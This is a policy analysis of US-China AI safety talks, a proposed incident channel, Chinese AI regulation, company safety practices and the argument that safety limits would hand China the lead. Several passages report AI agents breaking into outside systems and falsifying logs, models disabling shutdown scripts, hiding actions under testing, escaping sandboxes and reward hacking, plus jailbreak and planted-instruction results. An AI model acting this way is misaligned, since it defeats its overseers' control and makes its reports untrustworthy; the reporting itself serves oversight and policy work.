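Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

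Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. At the APEC summit, he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Bessent reported a second understanding, on military AI, but described it in two different ways in one sentence. He said first that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI would not be autonomous in "major military actions". Only the first version would clearly rule out a missile defence system that fires without waiting for a person. Taken literally, that version is also hard to reconcile with American plans. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, notes that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced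 an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes the military understanding. China's account includes only Xi's general remark about human control. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered much less, but it is better evidence of an agreement because both governments published it.

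As of early December, neither government appears to have published any guardrails, named its contact points or announced that the incident channel is working. It is unclear whether officials held the November exchange promised in the September texts, or whether the leaders' conversation counted as that exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

### How an incident channel would work

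Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and the agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese investigators see an intrusion coming from American servers. They cannot tell whether the US government ordered it, and the US government may not know it happened.

OpenAI's agents carried out two similar intrusions in 2026, neither against China. In June one got into an Australian government portal without permission, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In July almost 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and then falsified logs to hide what they had done, VOA reported. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought it unclear how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that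 such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

The governments would first have to agree on what to report. The consultant Paul Triolo suggested to VOA that one trigger could be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's test, because Hugging Face is based in the United States, but it might not meet Chan's. A low threshold would produce many reports of minor but embarrassing events. Under a high threshold, a government might wait to assess the damage and miss the hours when a warning is most useful.

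Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government can admit an accident, but it is unlikely to report an attack it ordered. The channel would therefore be most useful for accidents and for attacks by criminals or terrorists, whom neither government wants to protect.

Companies would have to tell their own governments before either government could warn the other. In the hospital example, the company would know that a test had gone wrong long before any official did. Triolo thinks both countries would need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Lim and Kok report that Manoj Harjani of RSIS in Singapore called private-sector involvement a missing element.

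Someone must also be able to answer at any hour and understand the message. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. The obvious American candidate is CAISI, which has a small budget and no permanent head. China's closest equivalent is a coalition of research institutions without regulatory power. Neither could order a company to shut down its agents, so the staff would need a way to quickly contact people who could. Sisson thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident that affected the control of nuclear weapons.

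Secrecy is probably the hardest part. To prove that an intrusion was an accident, the American side might want to share the agent's logs and the software flaw it used. But China could use the same flaw for its own attacks, and the logs might show what an unreleased model can do. The Chinese side would reveal something about its defences just by asking about the intrusion. In a case like the Hugging Face one, the logs might also be unreliable, because the agents had altered them.

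A first message could avoid much of this by giving only the time, the systems affected, a statement that the event was unintended and the steps being taken to stop it. Chan has proposed starting with such "selective sharing", including discussion of incidents that are already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The receiving government would still have to decide whether to believe the message, but it could check part of it by seeing whether the intrusion stopped when the sender said it would.

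### Hotlines, and calls that went unanswered

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the AI channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". The actual link between Washington and Moscow was a pair of teleprinters. The two governments opened it in 1963 because their messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were only going to investigate. The Soviet Union could see the planes but not their purpose, and an AI channel would be used to clear up similar uncertainty.

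A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is an even closer model. Each promised to notify the other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a nuclear war. They could narrowly define which incidents required notification because nuclear weapons are few and governments own them all. That would be harder for AI agents, which are numerous and mostly run by private companies.

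The American record with China is worse. After American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In 2001, after a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, American diplomats had trouble reaching Chinese officials for hours. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The equipment was not to blame in any of these cases. Chinese leaders probably wanted to settle their position before talking, and refusing to talk was also a way to protest.

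An AI channel might avoid some of this if technical staff had standing permission to acknowledge a message and exchange basic facts without waiting for a political decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the Straits Times that the two sides need only accept that they share vulnerabilities, and don't have to trust each other first. But someone in Beijing would have to grant that permission in advance and not withdraw it during a dispute over Taiwan. The two governments could send regular test messages to check whether anyone was answering.

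### The case for talks

The best argument for talks is that both countries are exposed to the same accidents. Bessent said his discussions with He covered uncontrolled agents, and terrorists or criminals who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bessent thought Beijing had become more worried about its own open-weight models, partly because Moonshot's Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. Brown reports Bessent's view without Chinese confirmation.

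Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks non-binding technical exchanges are possible. Researchers could compare ways to confine a powerful model during tests, or ways to test models that behave differently when they detect that they are being evaluated. The OpenAI cases make confinement an urgent subject, and a country would benefit from a better way to confine a model even if its rival used it too.

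Others want talks as a way to learn about China. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who said dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She also mentioned learning about China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This argument might persuade sceptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a good reason to say less in the talks.

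### The case against

Chinese officials would learn from the talks as well. VOA reported that Trump has made clear he does not want to share America's technological lead. Discussing how laboratories test their best models could reveal what those models can do. Bessent's November agenda carries more of this risk than an emergency line alone would. Officials could reduce the risk by discussing test methods but not results.

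A second objection is that talks could slow one side more than the other, as people in both countries suspect. Trump at first dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese state media called Dario Amodei's warnings fearmongering that would favour America. Both were attacking restrictions on AI development, which the September agreement does not contain. The objection would apply to the "joint guardrails" if they became limits on what companies may build. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, prefers standards and guidelines to arms control, which he thinks is the wrong model for now because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data a treaty would need.

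Beijing might also offer to continue the talks in return for looser chip controls. Officials who negotiate tariffs also handle the AI talks, and China's suspension of nuclear talks in 2024 shows that it will break off one discussion over a dispute about something else. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks China needs to stop the spiral of export controls and sees its relationship with Trump as the best way to do it, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

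The American rule on rented chips was a small test of this theory. It came out days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI safety. If he were talking only to get relief from export controls, that would have been a good time to stop. But he may have been waiting to see what Trump would offer in Miami, and he gave up nothing by making a general remark about safety.

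### Did confidence in an American lead make talks easier?

Before Shenzhen, Chan said Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks on AI. In May, CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) had already quoted Bessent as saying the countries could talk because "we are in the lead". After Shenzhen, he described the United States as "obviously" ahead.

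Confidence in a US lead does not explain why the talks began when they did. Trump had claimed a large lead in January 2026, months before he agreed to a dialogue, and the talks did not stall when Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July. Other circumstances had changed more by the time the two governments agreed on a channel. Anthropic had released Mythos in April, whose hacking abilities alarmed officials in both countries, and OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems. Trump and Xi also had a trade truce to protect.

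Bessent's account of the risks depends on Chinese models being strong. He told Axios that they were 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones and that anyone could import them "without guardrails". If they were years behind, the United States would have less reason to fear them or to discuss them with China. On 8 September, less than two weeks before he proposed the notification system, he also warned that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026).

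The US lead may have been more useful for defending the talks than for starting them. Officials who negotiate with a rival need an answer to critics who call it weakness, and "we are ahead" is a convenient one, so such remarks are poor evidence of the size of the gap. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Beijing has less reason to accept limits that preserve a US advantage than to accept an emergency line, which would not slow either country's progress.

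A Chinese model that clearly took first place would test Chan's idea. If he is right, Trump would become less willing to talk. If fear of accidents is the main motive for the talks, they should continue, because the United States would have even more reason to want warnings from Beijing.

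## Chinese AI safety rules and what Chinese companies do

On 15 September 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". He pointed to guidelines that Chinese authorities had published the day before, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Those guidelines are voluntary, and the binding rules deal mainly with what chatbots tell the public. For severe risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, China relies mostly on guidance and on developers.

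### What a company must do before release

China's generative AI measures took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Launching a chatbot there involves four main steps.

1. The company checks its training data and discards sources that contain too much illegal material.
2. It tests the model's answers against a standard written by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.
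3. It registers its algorithm and sends a security assessment to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
4. The local office reviews the file and tries out the service, and the national office decides whether to approve it.

Under the 2024 version of TC260's standard, a company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of harmful output. It must test its model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a chatbot cannot pass by refusing all political questions.

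The list of 31 risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The rest are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. TC260 also told developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The required tests also don't check whether a model is good at breaking into computers.

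The measures do not cover models that a company only develops or uses internally, so they offer little protection against accidents during testing, like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Beijing can hold products back. Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the regulator finished the measures, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. But the measures were mainly about content.

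Most of the binding rules since then concern everyday harms. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, often with both a visible or audible notice and a hidden one in the file. This helps against fraud and fake news. A newer regulation on AI companions requires parental consent for children under 14 and bans virtual partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* by Concordia AI, a safety consultancy based in Beijing and Singapore.

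China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new clause on AI. It signals that lawmakers care about AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the clause created no new legal requirements.

### Guidance on severe risks

TC260 covers severe risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has revised every September since 2024. In the first version, TC260 did not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. In version 2.0 (2025), it added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it also sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, so that safety measures could match the danger. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that version 2.0 was not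 binding but might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that hid their actions when they detected that they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to raise their scores. It also raises the possibility that AI will improve itself faster than people can foresee or control.

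The framework acknowledges that people can remove the safeguards from an open-source model and that nobody can then repair every copy. This is awkward for China, because its leading developers mostly release their models' weights. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, Beijing may respond by grading open-weight models by risk.

The same document also lists export controls imposed by "individual countries" among the risks inherent in AI, alongside made-up answers and poisoned training data. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, notes that it also covers threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare". The document's criteria for trustworthy AI include a right not to be forced to take sides, which China's ambassador had also demanded at the UN dialogue in Geneva two months earlier.

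A developer can ignore the framework without breaking the law but may still face consequences. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can judge companies against it when supervising them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described the 2025 version as a way for the Cyberspace Administration to keep its influence without rushing out new binding law.

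Rules on AI agents come closest to turning this guidance into obligations. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents. The Standard reports that they required developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, said would be the world's first.

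TC260 now has a working group on AI safety, whose work includes writing standards for rogue AI. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one of his deputies comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries could recognise each other's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

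Other official bodies see less urgency. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, accepts that very advanced AI could escape control but thinks this is unlikely in the near term, so it ranks the problem as a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. A set of official guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mentions frontier risks only briefly.

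### What companies promise and what they publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (Z.ai), signed voluntary safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. They promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses, set up safety teams and be open about what their models can do. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who saw "a surprising consensus" with American developers in these commitments.

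Seven months later, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a more detailed plan, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers misuse for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, as well as large-scale manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, a developer sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable danger. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more limited release. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend work on it or stop offering it.

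Shanghai AI Laboratory then used the method to test leading models from China and elsewhere. It found that none had crossed a red line or reached the yellow line for hacking, but it could not rule out that most had reached the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory is a state-backed research institute, and commercial developers did not have to adopt its framework. By June 2026, none of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published a framework of its own.

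Few companies publish test results either. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine models had them by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

SemiAnalysis's counting method makes this percentage look worse. Arab48, a news site that summarised the method, reports that every size and version of a model counted separately and that results for a flagship model did not carry over to its variants. A company that published thorough tests of its flagship and then released nine smaller versions without publishing tests of those would score 10%. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by these figures and against assuming that unpublished tests never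 took place.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. It gave no comparable figures for American companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their main launches.

Chinese developers also say little about accidents. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* (Colville 2026), by an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, examines their technical papers. The papers describe agents exploiting network access they already had and sometimes crashing a company's own systems. None reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming outsiders. Such incidents may not have happened, or companies may not have disclosed them. Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents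 to the authorities but not to the public, and American federal law does not generally require public disclosure either.

What companies publish can also depend on the state. Z.ai published a list of security flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, all of which the company said were already known. The list later disappeared from its website, and the company now says it will publish future findings through state databases.

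### The AI Safety Index

The most widely cited comparison of companies' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The July 2026 edition ranks nine companies.

| Rank | Company | Country | Answered the survey | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | US | Yes | Pass |
| 2 | OpenAI | US | Yes | Pass |
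| 3 | Google DeepMind | US | Yes | Pass |
| 4 | Meta | US | Yes | Pass |
| 5 | Z.ai | China | Yes | Pass |
| 6 | Alibaba Cloud | China | No | Pass |
| 7 | xAI | US | No | F |
| 8 | DeepSeek | China | No | F |
| 9 | Mistral | France | No | F |

A company can pass with a poor grade. In the previous edition, from December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C, while the three Chinese companies got a D or D−.

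Seven reviewers graded each company from A to F in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators collected up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. The evidence came mostly from public documents and a survey the institute sent to the companies.

A comparison with the list in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) shows that the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit. A company that tests its models privately, or publishes mainly in Chinese, will probably get a lower grade than its conduct deserves. Only one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in China.

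The index grades may also overstate Chinese companies' safety efforts, since reviewers thought the grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership. The reviewers described leaving the most extreme risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity". But they credited Z.ai with being more open than its Chinese peers and Alibaba with doing better than expected on safety benchmarks.

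American companies do not set a high standard for comparison. No company scored above a C− for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

### How well the safeguards work

In September 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

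Other testers found much the same as CAISI, whose interest in the result is a reason for caution. In December 2025 China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reported that an old and simple jailbreak had made both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max give dangerous weapons instructions. OpenAI had long since blocked the same jailbreak, and it closed the testers' accounts when they tried it. In its own technical papers, DeepSeek reported a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models. Even the state think tank CAICT found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks.

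NIST (2026), CAISI's parent body, reported in July that GLM-5.2, a newer model from Z.ai, seemed more resistant to jailbreaks and planted instructions than other Chinese open-weight models. But it added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around even good safeguards.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out that same month with little protection against misuse for hacking. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write working attacks or carrying out offensive operations in their tests. The American models ran with some safeguards off, so these tests do not show how much more hacking help an ordinary user could get from K3 than from an American model. In August, according to The Standard, K3 also bypassed the sealed-off environment UK AISI was testing it in.

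Strict safeguards can hinder defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful.

Chinese developers began to take hacking risks more seriously in the second half of 2026. In August Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company first gave access to selected partners, and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters' Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. Two weeks is long enough to fix some problems with Z.ai's own service, but once the weights are released, people can run the model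 without the screening.

Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from its training data. This lowered the model's score on the company's own test from 90.5% to 81%. The drop doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement it would otherwise have made over the older K3, which had scored 33%.

Independent tests also show a large rise in hacking ability. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 95% on one of them, compared with 58% for K3. The new model was also much better at long programming tasks. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a large program has many of the skills an attacker needs, whether or not its developer has removed examples of attacks. Since the weights are public, others can also try to train the missing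 skills back in.

Concordia AI runs its own tests of frontier models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its measures of risk had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to its *AI Safety in China*.

### Research, and who pays for it

Chinese researchers publish often on severe risks. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the six months to May 2024, and identified 11 groups that wrote a substantial portion of them. Topics included making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests of whether models seek power. Chinese teams have since worked on safer models for designing proteins and on testing whether AI agents can copy themselves.

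A count of papers shows that China has people who can do this research, but not whether Chinese developers use the results. There is some evidence that developers are at least studying the problems. In June 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score instead of doing the task. The team concluded that reward hacking is unavoidable when developers train a model long enough towards an imperfect goal. OpenAI thinks the same behaviour was a main cause of the Hugging Face break-in. ByteDance set up a new safety department in the autumn.

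China has few AI safety jobs outside companies and universities. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that lack of money is a bigger obstacle than attitudes, because independent safety organisations in China have almost no funding. China has 539 billionaires by Forbes' count, but charities must accept government supervision and work under the Communist Party's leadership, so donors have little room to support independent critics. ChinaTalk concludes that the government has to lead. The China AI Safety and Development Association is unlikely to lead, since the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that its main role was to represent China abroad, not to test models at home.

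### Severe risks or political control?

Brian Tse is the best-known defender of the view that China takes severe risks seriously. In Time magazine, he urged the United States to do the same. He can point to mandatory testing before release, the Shanghai framework and the growing attention to loss of control in official documents, several of which he discusses in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. TC260 writes its frameworks mainly for Chinese developers and regulators, so their purpose is not just diplomatic. A government that cared only about its image would also have little reason to draft a mandatory standard for agents.

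China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, thinks outsiders hear what they want to hear. It argues that the Party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that parts of the official idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek fits this view. The models that complied so readily with malicious requests also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. In 2025, DeepSeek's models were therefore strong in the areas the regulator tests but weak in others.

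Chinese officials may see these goals as compatible. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that version 2.0 of the framework should protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. An official can sincerely worry about all three and still put political stability first.

The pre-release tests are the best guide to which risks Chinese regulators put first. The Cyberspace Administration can already keep a chatbot off the market, and it requires companies to submit test results. TC260 could add questions about hacking or biological weapons by revising its standard, without a new law. It has known about these dangers since at least 2024, but it has set pass marks for politics, discrimination and over-cautious refusals and not for them. Reliable tests for severe risks are harder to write, and the US government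 does not require them before release either. But the regulator could still have learned something about Kimi K3 from an imperfect hacking test, and UK AISI and CAISI had one ready within a week.

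## The argument that US safety limits would let China win

In early November 2026 President Trump told CBS that China "has no guardrails" on AI, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. That is wrong about chatbots, though nearer the truth about severe risks. The remark belongs to a common argument against safety rules in the United States:

1. Safety limits would slow American developers.
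2. China would not slow down.
3. The American lead is small enough to lose.
4. Losing it would be worse than the risks that the limits would reduce.

Anyone who accepts all four premises has a good reason to oppose the limits. But limits can range from a duty to report accidents to a ban on training larger models, and the argument is much stronger against some than others.

### How people in Washington use it

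Transformer recounts that when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. It also quotes Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, on how Washington works: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US in AI* (2025) reported that in November 2025 Trump called for one federal standard to replace state AI laws, warning that China could otherwise "easily catch" the United States. PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun* reported that David Sacks had worried in June 2025 about fear "crippling this wonderful progress". Complying with 50 sets of rules does take companies time. But a single federal standard could be stricter than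 any state's, so this is more a complaint about inconsistent rules than an argument against limits. Trump also raised an objection unrelated to China, accusing the states of producing "woke AI".

The argument came up again on 13 September 2026, the day after *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Asked whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted some guardrails, but none that would make the country lose its edge over China.

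By November Trump had softened a little, telling CBS "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). With a lead of four to nine months, American developers would fall to second only if a rule delayed them by more than that, and to a deep second only if the delay were much longer.

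The White House's own testing programme puts most of the burden on American companies, as opponents of regulation warn that safety rules will. The burden is light because the programme is voluntary. In August officials told developers that it would not cover open-weight models. The Straits Times described this as sparing Chinese rivals, while Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) described an exemption for open-weight models in general. Both relied on unnamed sources, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the official text. Under either description, the exemption covers most leading Chinese models and few of the best American ones. Amodei had wanted mandatory reviews of both open-weight and closed models.

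### What the limits would slow

David Sacks and other advisers warned in June 2026 that overzealous testing could slow the deployment of American models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Slower deployment reduces a company's sales, and eventually the money it has for chips. But it need not slow development much, because the company can train its next model while the government tests the last one. American developers already hold back many finished models for months. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, talked to officials about preserving the centre's power, which it probably would not have done if it thought testing would let China take the lead.

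Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, objected more broadly in August that a regulatory regime would strangle growth and be obsolete within 48 hours. Rules that name particular tests could become outdated quickly, but a duty to report accidents or let inspectors in would not.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who get the same access as employees and check whether a company keeps its safety promises. Anthropic began working with some in the autumn and still took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in November, though that is a short trial. The first premise, that safety limits slow development, is weak for the first three elements but plainly true of the last two, which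 are meant to slow it.

Weak safeguards can cost time as well, as the suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June showed.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. China's national plans are consistent with that view. The 2017 plan aims for world-leading AI by 2030, and the 2025 "AI Plus" plan sets targets for adoption. The US has talked more explicitly about a race. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

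Spending also suggests that China is not rushing to build superintelligence. Its four largest internet companies were expected to invest less than a seventh as much in 2026 as their five American counterparts. Beijing's decision to hold up Nvidia chips in Hong Kong is further evidence against a rush.

Some Chinese companies do aim to build superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to it with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cited the roadmap as a reason why an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The investment is large for a Chinese company, but it is about 7% of what the five American companies were expected to invest in 2026 alone.

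Chinese leaders' speeches support both readings. ABC News reported that they call for faster development and technological self-reliance, but also for control of the risks. In his September article, state security minister Chen Yixin named Claude and GPT as examples of models that could help attackers turn software flaws into weapons. Fear of American models could make Beijing more cautious about AI or more eager to develop its own.

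Chinese state media rejected Amodei's call to slow down. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times describing the call as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". But Amodei had paired the slowdown with tighter chip controls on China, so the reaction is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat an even-handed offer. Three days after his essay, China's foreign ministry called for stronger safeguards against AI getting out of control.

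All this is good evidence against a state-led race to superintelligence. It is weaker evidence against the second premise, which requires only that Chinese companies carry on as they are while American ones slow down. Few Chinese companies seem likely to stop voluntarily. Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights was unusual enough to make news.

Chinese developers might slow down involuntarily, though, because part of their progress depends on American chips and models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* forecasts that American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. It also says that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, helps Chinese developers as much as having four times as many chips would. If American companies released better models less often, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

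### How much delay a lead can pay for

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he thinks democracies should slow down by no more than their lead, which most estimates put well below a year.

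To see what a lead makes possible, suppose the United States is seven months ahead and all its developers work at half their normal pace for six months. A month of progress here means the improvement either country usually makes in a month. In the right-hand column, a third of China's progress depends on America's and slows with it.

| | China unaffected | A third of China's progress slows too |
|---|---|---|
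| US progress in the six months | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese progress in the six months | 6 | 5 |
| Lead afterwards | 4 | 5 |
| Longest US delay before the lead is gone | 7 | 10.5 |

In the right-hand column, four of the five months of Chinese progress come from the independent two-thirds and one comes from the dependent third, which would normally have produced two. If American developers stayed at half pace, the lead would last 14 months in the first case and 21 in the second, which gives the delays in the last row, both under a year.

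The example assumes that both countries normally improve at the same rate, that the slowdown affects capability and not just release dates, and that American developers return to full speed afterwards. It also assumes that the dependent third of China's progress slows at once. But Chinese developers could go on learning from American models they have not yet matched, so the lead after six months might be closer to four months than five, with China slowing later. The one-third figure is itself a guess chosen for convenience, because nobody has measured the dependent share.

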